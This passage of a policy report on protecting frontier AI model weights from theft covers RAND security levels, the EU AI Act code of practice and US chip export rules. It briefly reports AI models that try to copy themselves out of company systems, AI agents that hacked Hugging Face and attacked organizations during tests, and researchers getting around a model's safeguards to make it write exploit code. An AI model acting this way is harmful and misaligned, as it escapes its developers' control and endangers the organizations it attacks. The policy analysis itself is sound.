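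The standard leaves out most of the controls that SL5 needs, including nearly everything in existing high-security rules, and concentrates on what takes years to arrange. Chipmakers have to build security features into a processor before its design goes to the factory, so waiting until the chips are on sale is too late. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the host computer's processor to keep their memory private, and commercial chipmakers do not plan for physical attacks. Buildings need continuous walls and no windows, in line with US government rules for rooms that hold top intelligence secrets. Vetting staff in five tiers also requires an organization that few companies have.

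Companies can learn from this draft what to start building, but auditors could not yet do much with it. Each company sets its own cap on outgoing data, and its own security chief may certify the building. The draft leaves open whether such self-certification is worth much compared with a government's. It also expresses doubt that private background checks are enough. It requires companies to screen incoming data for hidden attacks on their models, although nobody yet knows how to do that reliably. Neither list covers SL4, the level that Google DeepMind and Anthropic recommend for the industry's most dangerous models.

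### Why the least careful developer matters most

The argument for holding all developers to one standard starts with who bears the harm from a theft. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, points out that the company bears only a fraction of it. Likewise, if a foreign state plants a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, the company's profits do not suffer in peacetime. Companies therefore have too little reason to spend on security, and competition discourages them further.

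Part of the argument for a shared standard is that a thief can choose the least protected of several comparable models. A standard would force that model's developer to improve its security. It would also protect careful companies from a competitive disadvantage, provided each trusts that the rules really bind its rivals.

A made-up example shows how much the weakest developer can matter. Five developers have equally capable models. Four each face a 5 percent chance per year of having their weights stolen, and the fifth faces a 30 percent chance. The chance of no thefts in a given year is 0.95⁴ × 0.70, or about 57 percent, which leaves about a 43 percent chance of at least one.

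| Illustrative case | Four careful developers | Weak developer | At least one theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% each | 30% | 43% |
| Careful ones improve | 1% each | 30% | 33% |
| Weak one catches up | 5% each | 5% | 23% |
| All reach the best level | 1% each | 1% | 5% |

Bringing the weak developer up to the standard that the four careful developers already meet helps more than cutting those four developers' risk to a fifth of its current level. It is probably also cheaper, since the weak developer would be adopting measures that others already use.

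The calculation assumes that the thefts are independent, but all five companies may run the same flawed software. Such shared flaws strengthen the argument. In the extreme case, any attack that works against a careful developer also works against the weak one, so the chance of at least one theft is the weak developer's 30 percent. More spending by the four careful developers would not lower that chance, but reducing the weak developer's risk to 5 percent would lower it to 5 percent.

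The standard would achieve less if attackers switched targets. Once the fifth developer is harder to steal from, thieves may put more effort into the other four. If each of the five then faced an 8 percent risk, the chance of at least one theft would be 34 percent, and the standard would have delivered less than half of the expected gain.

The assumption that the models are equally capable matters most. If the weak developer's model is a year behind and thieves want only the best, the relevant risk is the 19 percent that comes from the other four developers. Cutting their risk to 1 percent each lowers the total to 4 percent, while improving the weak developer's security doesn't reduce it. A sensible standard would therefore apply to models based on their capabilities, regardless of the company's size or nationality. It would be useful only for models more capable than those whose weights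 anyone can download.

### How other industries enforce security rules

The electricity and payment card industries have had the same trouble with weak members. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of American security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, describes how utilities came to accept common rules. In 1965 a failure in Ontario cut off power to more than 30 million people in Canada and the northeastern United States. The industry then set up a body to oversee voluntary standards, which some companies did not fully follow. After the largest blackout in the grid's history, in 2003, Congress made the standards enforceable.

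AI developers have less reason than utilities to police one another. One utility's failure can black out its neighbors, so they all want it to do better, whereas an AI company may suffer little when a rival has its model weights stolen, and may even benefit from the rival's embarrassment. This makes it harder to rely on an industry body alone in AI.

Mitch and colleagues found that every working system needs four things: a body with authority and enough staff, clear requirements, a way to check compliance, and consequences for those who fall short. American health privacy rules cover more than a million organizations, yet at one point the office enforcing them had only 60 investigators. The frontier AI industry is small enough that inspectors could know every company well.

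The study describes four possible arrangements for AI and rates them as follows.

| Arrangement | Who would run it | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | A government institute, under a new law that covers all developers of high-risk models | High | High | High |
| Approval for federal use | The agency that already approves cloud services for the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
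| Industry certification | A consortium of developers, with outside auditors | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Each company, with advice, intelligence and testing from the government | Low | Low | Low |

Only the mandatory arrangement explicitly lists defense against state attackers as a goal. It also involves the most intrusive checks, with inspections, government teams that try to break in, and protection for whistleblowers. Approval for federal use would reach only companies that want to sell to the government, and overly strict requirements might drive them away. A consortium could publicly expel a member but could not compel anyone to join.

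The ratings are informed judgements, because there is too little public data on break-ins in the industries Mitch and colleagues studied to show which kind of system produces the best security. Their cases all come from the United States, so the table is little guide to what would work between countries. They argue that the choice of system should depend on how dangerous one thinks the models are. Anyone who expects catastrophe should accept the drawbacks of mandatory rules, but otherwise certification can be enough.

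### Cost and delay

Critics of strict security worry mainly that it will slow research, and at SL5 that worry is reasonable. Under the draft standard, researchers could not write and run code interactively inside a weight enclave, because all code there would first have to be tested and cryptographically signed. Enclaves at different sites could not connect directly, so large transfers between them would have to travel on encrypted disks. The draft acknowledges that this might make it impossible to train one model across several data centers.

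Thiergart herself argued in 2025 that the strict compartmentalization of government secrecy programs would reduce AI companies' productivity too much to be practical. Security clearances take too long, many of the industry's technical staff are not American citizens, and few leading engineers would agree to move to a remote desert data center. She concluded that the industry would have to adapt government methods where possible and otherwise invent new ones.

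Full-scale SL5 data centers would also be expensive. Nevo estimates that they would cost tens of billions of dollars and proposes that the government own them. Smaller facilities that only run finished models could be built sooner. According to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), proven technology is already sufficient to build these to SL5, using data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction. Because operators would have to accept limited connections, fixed software and tight restrictions on who may enter, RAND recommends such facilities mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would not protect a model during training or experiments, and Thiergart and colleagues expect a growing share of a frontier model's value to come from research inside the company.

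Nevo proposes dealing with the delay by developing the tools now and deciding later whether to use them. Preparing a secure data center does not slow research until researchers have to move into it. This is a good approach for the next few years, but it postpones the problem. Once companies can switch to SL5, the first to do so would still be slower than its rivals, so the competition that discourages spending on security today would also discourage the switch. Developing the tools early is useful only if governments or companies also agree on when everyone has to switch.

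A requirement can also apply only to the models that justify it. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, would leave low-risk models unregulated and reserve government-audited data centers and security clearances for the most dangerous ones, with the government sharing the cost. That would address much of Mitch and colleagues' concern about small firms, which struggle with the paperwork of defense contracting. It would not address their worry that Chinese developers without similar rules could gain ground, because only a standard that also covers those developers could do so.

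### Outdated lists, paper compliance and help for attackers

Written cybersecurity standards go out of date quickly because attackers get new AI tools every few months. When auditors reviewed the US rules for chemical plants in 2020, the government had not updated their cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade. Rules can lag even when experts keep the underlying standards current. NIST added 80 controls to its requirements for contractors targeted by foreign states in May 2026, but the Pentagon's certification program still uses 24 controls from the 2021 version and can't change without a new round of rulemaking, as Mondaq explains.

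An advantage of the RAND levels is that each refers to a class of attacker. If criminals learn a technique that only states had in 2024, SL3 keeps its meaning, but the list of security measures it requires has to grow. An agreement between countries could name the level and leave the list to a technical body that revises it every year, without reopening the agreement. A company certified one year might then need further measures to be certified the next.

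A company can also satisfy a list without being secure. One security expert told Mitch and colleagues that organizations under rigid rules may treat compliance as a "check-the-box" exercise. GitLab adds that too many controls can weaken security, because employees find ways around those that seem pointless. Self-reporting makes the problem worse. American defense contractors once certified their own cybersecurity, but auditors who checked a sample in 2019 found that firms had not consistently implemented the required safeguards. Health care organizations that had assessed themselves did no better. Automatic checks can also mislead, as some of the scanning tools that payment card firms use for certification missed known flaws.

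The best remedy is to test a company's security by attacking it. Nevo wants American intelligence and military hackers to test the most important AI systems every quarter with the methods of a hostile state, including undisclosed software flaws, physical entry and the passwords of real employees. Such a test is better evidence of whether a company meets SL4 or SL5 than any checklist. Checklists are still useful for finding out why an attack worked, and commercial testers could probably carry out the attacks at SL3.

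The opposite worry is that a detailed public standard tells attackers what to expect. This is a weak objection to publishing general requirements. NIST's catalogue has been public for years, and cryptographers have long designed systems assuming that the attacker knows everything except the key. The objection is stronger for details such as the exact limit on outgoing data or the location of sensors, but a standard can require a limit and sensors without publishing those details. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy 2026) cites a precedent in export controls, where for decades the government published the encryption strength or processor speed at which the rules applied but kept its assessment methods classified.

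### What would make the yardstick acceptable abroad

Most of this yardstick is American. The SL5 draft takes its building rules from American intelligence agencies and its encryption tests from a federal standard, and the background questionnaire is modeled on the form for US security clearances. NIST announced in August 2025 that it would write its own selections from the catalogue for AI systems, as THE Journal's *Proposed NIST Cybersecurity Guidelines Aim to Safeguard AI Systems* (2025) reports. An official version would carry more weight in the United States but would look even more like American regulation to other countries. The stated purpose adds to that impression. Nevo writes of securing "America's strategic AI assets", and in 2025 Thiergart described the Task Force's mission as making SL5 available to American companies.

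The scale is neutral between countries. For a Chinese developer, the attackers that SL5 should stop include the American National Security Agency. The developer might well aim for SL5, but it would be unlikely to rely on encryption devices approved by American agencies. A common standard would therefore have to define the required result and let countries choose how to achieve it. For example, it could require two encryption devices from unrelated makers, a rule any country could apply, instead of naming an American certificate, which would exclude many countries.

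Other industries already write rules this way. The chemical rules set 18 security objectives and let each plant decide how to meet them, and the payment card standard accepts an alternative safeguard if a firm can show that it works as well. But an assessor has to judge whether the alternative is good enough, and countries could dispute that judgment. Background checks would be the hardest case. Police records and privacy law differ widely between countries, and Thiergart and colleagues have not yet settled how to screen foreign citizens or staff in offices abroad, even for American companies.

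Foreign governments would also want to know who checks compliance. Letting companies certify themselves will not reassure them, and few would let American military hackers test their national champions. Allies would more readily accept local auditors who follow one published procedure, with governments recognizing each other's certificates. Rivals would need stronger proof. Other countries would also need a vote on changes to the list, which they lack while RAND or an American task force writes it. Mitch and colleagues found that firms are more likely to regard rules as legitimate if they helped shape them, and the same is probably true of governments.

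Secrecy could prevent all of this. Arnold proposes classifying the most dangerous models, and the methods for building them, as state secrets, which would make it very hard for a foreign auditor to confirm anything. According to De Mooy, the US government also intends to keep secret its framework for reviewing frontier models before release. If it does, other countries will be unable to adopt or recognize the framework's requirements.

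An international standard would most likely start at SL3. Criminals and disloyal employees threaten developers in every country, and SL3 measures take a year or less to implement and don't require governments to share military technology. States' interests diverge at SL4 and SL5, because a government that helps foreign developers reach those levels makes it harder for its own intelligence agencies to spy on them.

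## The European Union's code of practice: a legal duty that reaches foreign companies

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required any company that sells a highly capable AI model in the EU to protect that model against theft, wherever the company is based. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to do this, and since August 2026 a regulator has been able to demand evidence and impose fines.

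### From the law to the code

Article 55 of the Act covers general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". These models can do many kinds of task, like the ones behind chatbots, and are capable enough to cause large-scale harm, for instance to public health or security. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Among other duties, the article requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure (paragraph 1(d), as reproduced by activeMind.legal), so the duty covers the data center as well as the model file.

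The Act leaves open what "adequate" means, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed independent experts to write a code of practice. Signing the code is voluntary. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the code. Companies that do not sign have the same duty, but *Article 55* requires them to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The code is a stopgap until the EU has an official technical standard on the subject, which companies can then rely on instead.

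The security rules are in the code's third chapter, available in full as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to five to fifteen companies. They warned that the threshold of 10²⁵ operations could soon cover hundreds of models, and asked the Commission to confine the duties to frontier models.

### The attackers a company must plan for

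Like RAND's scale, the chapter starts with the attacker. Each signatory must write a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its defenses should stop. These must include insiders, outside attackers who do not work for a state, and any others the company expects, given what its models can do now and will probably be able to do later.

The chapter defines the outside attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no prior access to the target. RAND describes the criminal groups that SL3 should stop in almost exactly the same way, but gives the budget in dollars.

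The drafters seem to have considered naming RAND's SL3 in the code. A sample company policy by METR, which appears to follow the third draft of March 2025, calls for security "meeting at least RAND SL3". The final text mentions RAND's report only as an example of guidance and calls for companies to explain how far their measures align with it. The minimum attacker that companies must defend against has stayed about the same, but a company can comply without stating a level, so companies' goals are harder to compare.

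The code defines insiders broadly, including senior managers, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, and AI models that try to copy themselves out of its systems. Anthropic signed the code, but its security policy excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats it promises to protect against. A Security Goal with the same exclusion seems unlikely to satisfy the chapter.

The compulsory minimum does not include state attackers. The clause on other expected attackers should cover them for a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which clearly has to expect them. But a company that names a capable state in its goal must then take measures that meet the goal, and Anthropic says that no frontier developer has adequate protection against the most capable states. Companies therefore have a reason to set goals no higher than they can already meet. The Commission decides whether that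 is acceptable.

### What the chapter asks companies to do

An appendix sets out 25 objectives, each with at least one measure for achieving it. The main measures are these.

| Purpose | Measures |
|---|---|
| Securing accounts, networks and devices | Multi-factor login, separate guest networks, filters against phishing, regular software updates |
| Protecting the weights | A register of every place that holds a copy, alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device, 256-bit encryption, restricted entry to data centers |
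| Hardening the interfaces through which people and programs reach the weights | Explicit approval for each person and program, with a check at least every six months, security reviews of the code, limits on the rate of output |
| Guarding against insiders, including the model itself | Background checks, staff training, isolated environments for models, checks for tampering in the training data |
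| Testing the defenses | Simulated attacks, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, integrity tests of staff, constant monitoring |

Most of this also appears in RAND's work, but the European list is much less specific than RAND's 262 controls for SL3. For example, it calls for a limit on the rate of output without giving a number, and it calls for hardware that keeps weights encrypted during use, but only "as appropriate". A company may replace almost any listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and may phase measures in as its models become more capable. This flexibility helps the code fit companies in different countries, but it leaves much to the judgment of whoever checks a company's measures.

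The provision on outside testing is weak because the chapter requires independent security reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate". A company that trusts its own security team can test itself, despite the poor record of self-assessment among American defense contractors. The code also does little to protect algorithmic insights. General measures such as multi-factor login protect research documents too, but the special safeguards all concern the weights.

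### When the duty ends

The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. This is sensible as far as theft goes, because a thief could download the better model instead. The commitment also ends for any model when the developer publishes or securely deletes the weights.

How long a company must protect a model depends on the progress of open-weight models. If the blog rud.is is right that the downloadable GLM 5.3 equals Anthropic's Mythos 5, the commitment still covers Mythos 5, because Mythos 5 is not inferior to it. A slightly better open-weight release would end the commitment for Mythos 5. If Chinese models trail American ones by six to twelve months, as Amodei describes, the commitment would cover a leading model for about a year at most.

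Applying the exemption would be difficult, because the chapter gives no method for comparing two models when each is better at something. A company might have a model that is worse than an open-weight rival at most tasks but much better at breaking into networks, and that model would still be worth stealing. The exemption also exempts companies from the checks against sabotage, but a hospital that relies on an older model still needs to know that nobody has tampered with it, even if better models are free to download. Article 55 contains no such exemption, so the Commission could still object, but a signatory that follows the code has good reason to expect that it won't.

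### What an American company has to write down

Suppose an American signatory plans to start selling a new model in Europe on 1 March 2027. By 15 February at the latest, it must have approved a framework that describes how it manages risks, including the security measures it will add as its models become more dangerous. It also has to write a Model Report, with a section on security that covers four points:

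- the Security Goal
- every security measure in place
- how the measures meet the goal, and how far they align with international standards or guidance such as RAND's
- a justification for each departure from the listed measures.

If the company stores its encryption keys in a different kind of device from the one the chapter specifies, it must describe the device and argue that it protects the keys equally well. It must also attach any reports by outside security reviewers, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. The company must give the whole report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the day sales begin. The office may allow up to 15 more business days if the company acts in good faith and sends an interim version.

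The company may black out passages only where national security law requires it, so the AI Office would normally be entitled to the kind of details that Anthropic removed from its public report in August. But if the United States classified its most dangerous models, as Arnold has proposed, the office could receive a report with the most important passages blacked out.

The duties continue after the launch. While the model is among the company's most capable, the company generally has to update the report at least every six months. If it discovers on 10 May that a contractor has copied the weights, it has to send the AI Office a first account by 15 May, updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The public gets a summary at most, and other governments have no right to the full report, so a certificate from Brussels would reassure Japan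 or Brazil only if they trusted the AI Office's judgment.

### Who signed and who stayed out

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and, according to TechInformed, criticized the rest as "overreach". Meta refused to sign any of it, calling the code too restrictive and saying Europe was heading "down the wrong path".

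Signing the code gives companies legal certainty. In *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that signatories can also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Only nine of the twenty companies that made the Seoul commitments have signed the code, and none of the nine is Chinese, Korean or Emirati. China's Zhipu and MiniMax made the Seoul commitments, which nobody enforces, but have not signed the code, which is backed by a regulator.

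The EU's AI Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, even if the provider is on another continent and offers the model for free, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. An open license does not remove the duties for models with systemic risk, according to the news site Arab48.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission had no power to enforce these rules in their first year. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, get access to models for evaluation and require a company to reduce a risk, according to the law firm newsletter WSGR Data Advisor (2026). It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that in extreme cases the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn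 from the market.

In 2026, an amending regulation postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that courts or schools use for important decisions, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The date for the general-purpose model rules did not change.

The AI Office used its powers quickly, sending its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received questions, and Arab48 reports that Chinese companies were among them. Many of the questions concerned copyright. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes separate security questions about how companies protect their models against physical, human and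 AI-related threats.

In October the office turned to two incidents from the summer, in which an OpenAI model hacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face and an Anthropic model attacked three organizations during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient. On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

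These cases could decide how far the security duty reaches. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company places a model on the market, and lawyers told the press in October that the incidents therefore fall outside it. The Commission could argue that the Act does apply, because the exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions" and the models reached real networks. Article 55 also requires providers to reduce risks that stem from a model's development. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

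If the lawyers are right, the Act probably does not require companies to protect an unreleased model from theft either. Yet a rival state would most like to steal the newest model, which has not been released. The code's signatories promise to protect their models "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release, but the Commission might be unable to fine a company for breaking a promise that goes further than the law.

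The AI Office also has limited means of checking what companies tell it. Agence Europe reports that 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety, while the chapter's lead authors wanted 100. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the office, and the Commission is building secure environments for testing models. Those tests can show a model's capabilities, but testing a developer's defenses requires trying to break into its network.

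The Commission could hire commercial testers to imitate attackers less capable than states, but it has no intelligence service to imitate a state. The Act leaves national security to the member states, some of which have capable agencies. But an American company would be very unlikely to invite French or German intelligence to attack its systems, and Washington would probably object. The EU would therefore have to rely on tests by the companies' own governments, or on documents.

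### Could the code become a world standard?

The chapter calls it a possible "starting point for global standards", and CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, thinks it may shape global expectations for frontier AI. The usual argument for this relies on the Brussels effect, a term from the legal scholar Anu Bradford. Companies that want to sell in Europe often follow European rules everywhere, because maintaining two versions of a product costs more.

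This argument applies especially well to weight security. A company can give European customers different privacy settings, but it gains little by protecting only the European copy of its weights, because a thief would steal a less protected copy elsewhere. Once a model is on sale in Europe, the chapter's requirements effectively apply to every copy in the world. This also gives some protection to people in countries without such a law.

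The code's effect depends on companies choosing to sell their best models in Europe. A company can instead keep its strongest model for internal research, offer it only to selected American customers, or release a weaker one in the EU. The code requires roughly SL3, which gives companies little reason to do this, because closing the small gap between their current security and SL3 would cost OpenAI or Anthropic much less than losing European customers. A requirement of SL4 or SL5 might well lead them to withhold their best models, so market access can probably spread SL3 but is unlikely to spread protection against states.

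The code's security duty also works poorly on developers that publish their weights, such as China's Zhipu, because it ends when the weights are released and probably does not apply before then. The European rules could still discourage publication, because signatories must first judge the risks of a release to be acceptable, and other providers must also assess and reduce those risks. But a developer with few European customers would lose little by ignoring the Commission, and Europeans could probably find copies of its model elsewhere. Each strong open-weight release also exempts weaker models from the security duty, so decisions made in China affect how many American models the code protects.

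American politics is another obstacle. President Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and Bloomberg says formal investigations could increase the tension. If the US government told American companies to withhold security details from EU regulators, they would have to choose which government to obey, and the exception for national security laws would make it easier to obey the US.

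### California and New York

The largest American developers also face state laws on weight security, which are less demanding. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a framework that covers insiders and outsiders who might alter or transfer the weights, but it does not specify how capable an attacker the security must withstand or what measures a company must take. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, for instance if a company does not follow its own framework. Companies must report a theft of weights under the California law only if it results in death or injury, whereas the European code requires a report on the theft itself within five days.

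New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, largely follows California's law but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours. The Californian law overlaps enough with the European code that METR (2025) wrote a sample framework for both. A company that fully meets the European chapter would need to do little more on weight security to comply with either state's law.

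## Chips in exchange for security: the American export rules

The European Union sets security duties for companies that want to sell in its market. The United States can do something similar with AI chips, because American companies design the best ones and American law lets the government decide who may buy them. In January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office, the Commerce Department used this power to set security terms for data centers abroad, without needing any other government to sign an agreement.

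### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs American export controls. Its AI Diffusion Rule divided the world into three groups of countries. The chips a company could receive depended on both where it was headquartered and where it wanted to put them, so a Chinese company could not get around the limits by building a data center in Malaysia.

| Group | Countries | Advanced chips | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
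|---|---|---|---|
| Close allies | 18, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and ten EU members | No limit | No license needed if the data center meets the core security terms |
| Countries of concern | China, Russia and others under an American arms embargo | License normally refused | License normally refused |
| Everyone else | For example Poland, Israel, India and the United Arab Emirates | About 50,000 advanced processors per country for 2025 to 2027, or 100,000 if its government reached an agreement with Washington | License normally refused to local companies |

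The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the caps in numbers of processors, and AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces most of the legal text. Orders of up to about 1,700 processors needed no license and did not count toward a country's cap, which spared most universities and hospitals both restrictions.

A company in the third group could avoid its country's cap by becoming a "validated end user", which gave it its own allowance of up to 320,000 processors in one country over two years. This was more than six times what all the other buyers in the country could import combined. Companies from the United States and the allied countries could get a worldwide version of the status, which let them place up to 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one country of the third group. In return, these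 companies had to accept the security terms.

The terms barred windows in data centers' server areas and required either guards on patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. Each year an outside assessor had to certify that the data centers met the strictest standard for cloud services that handle the US government's unclassified data, plus nine more controls from the NIST catalogue. Operators could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a country of concern.

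The rule required operators to keep model weights on machines that held no other organization's data. Operators also had to cap the rate at which data could leave through every interface that led to the weights. If a thief could extract the whole file within six months at the permitted rate, the operator had to limit that interface to a few defined functions, such as answering users' questions. For a ten-terabyte model, that threshold is about five megabits per second. The rule also put secret training techniques in the same top category of sensitivity as weights, which gave algorithmic insights some protection.

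The European code lets a company review its own security if it has the expertise. The American rule relied on accredited outsiders, and the bureau could inspect records and sites and withdraw a company's status. But the rule did not specify which attackers the defenses should stop, and a standard for unclassified data may not be enough to stop a capable state.

### The first export control on model weights

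The rule would also have imposed the first export controls on AI model weights, according to *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe. A developer would have needed a license to send the weights of a leading closed model anywhere in the world. Companies from the United States and the 18 allies would have been exempt if they stored the weights in a data center that met the core security terms. Even a British company's data center in London would have had to meet those terms. An American cloud company could also have kept the weights in Warsaw on the same terms, but a Polish company could have expected to be refused a license however good its security was.

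The control applied even to models that Americans had no part in making. If a French company had trained a leading model in France on Nvidia chips, it would have needed an American license to send the weights to a customer in Brazil.

The rule deliberately left two large gaps. Foreign customers could still use a closed model through its developer's servers, and developers could still publish weights, after which the control no longer applied. The rule also did not cover closed models trained with less computation than it would take to match the best open-weight model. As under the European code, each strong open-weight release would have removed protection from more closed models.

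The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the rule mainly by the danger of misuse. The preamble to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cited intelligence assessments that advanced models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and support powerful cyberattacks. The White House also had a commercial and strategic aim, to keep the training of frontier models in the United States and ensure that "the world's AI runs on American rails". The rule was therefore meant to protect the public from the misuse of stolen models and the United States from competitors, but foreign governments had reason to share only the first aim.

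### Why the rule was dropped, and what replaced it

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to "second-tier status". The last complaint had some substance, because the rule put ten of the EU's 27 members in the top group and the other 17 under the cap. One of those 17 was Poland, a NATO ally, which got the same limit as countries that have no alliance with the United States.

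The timing suggests a commercial motive as well. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) notes that President Trump was visiting the Middle East that week, along with American executives seeking AI investments. The firm adds that the new administration kept the underlying aim of denying the technology to adversaries.

The officials did not object to the security terms in particular, but the terms were dropped with the rest of the rule. The core terms were due to apply from January 2026, so no data center ever had to meet them, and it is unknown how many operators would have done so to get more chips. The bureau promised a replacement. More than a year later, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) still described the old rule as subject to a policy of non-enforcement.

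In the meantime the government negotiated with each buyer separately. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each to G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia. The approvals were conditional on strict security and reporting requirements, which the department's announcement did not detail. Deals like these let officials fit the terms to the buyer and avoid publicly ranking countries. But other governments that want the chips cannot tell what they would have to do to get them, and outsiders cannot judge whether the terms would prevent theft or only resale to China.

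### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a license before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could access either model. According to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

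The order concerned what people could do with a model through ordinary access, not how well Anthropic guarded its weights. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic says that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. The company had an obvious interest in this finding, but if it is right, the order denied allied users something they could get from a Chinese competitor.

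The legal basis was new. Lutnick relied partly on a regulation meant to keep technology from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, but he applied the license requirement to every foreigner. The law firm Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in the cloud was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's authority.

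The government lifted the order in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to selected American organizations, and on 30 June it withdrew the license requirement. Both models were available again the next day. The government had again granted access in exchange for security, this time on terms that an American company had to accept. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Lutnick's list of Anthropic's commitments, which were to look for security risks, work with the government on rules for releasing future models, and report malicious activity. According to Cyber Security News (2026), the department reserved the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic did not keep these commitments or if circumstances changed.

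Allied governments had no part in the decision. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it within days. The loss mattered in practice because Mythos finds software flaws that defenders need to fix. Governments at the G7 summit that month tried to revive a scheme for "trusted partners". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, concluded that countries should not rely on one supplier, saying "It is never a good idea to have one option" (quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026).

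Politicians who agree on little else, including Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands, joined calls for European independence in AI, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). The EU had launched a program to reduce its dependence on foreign technology earlier that month, so the order strengthened an existing policy. In Washington, Kerry (2026) argued in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* that the order worked against the administration's own drive to sell American AI abroad.

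Access widened afterwards. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the administration were going ahead with plans to give Mythos to 150 more organizations in over 15 countries. But the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access.

### Rented chips

An export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a license for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. It closed a gap in the earlier controls, which Chinese developers had been avoiding by renting Nvidia chips in data centers outside China. Because the license applies to the chips, which are plainly goods, the government may avoid the dispute over whether remote access is itself an export.

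The rule protects the American lead over Chinese developers. It also indirectly benefits the security of weights, since a thief needs chips to run a stolen model, though far fewer than to train one. Chinese companies can still copy much of a model's ability through distillation. The rule also burdens data center operators in third countries, which may now have to choose between Chinese customers and a dependable supply of American chips.

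### Turning the bargain into an agreement

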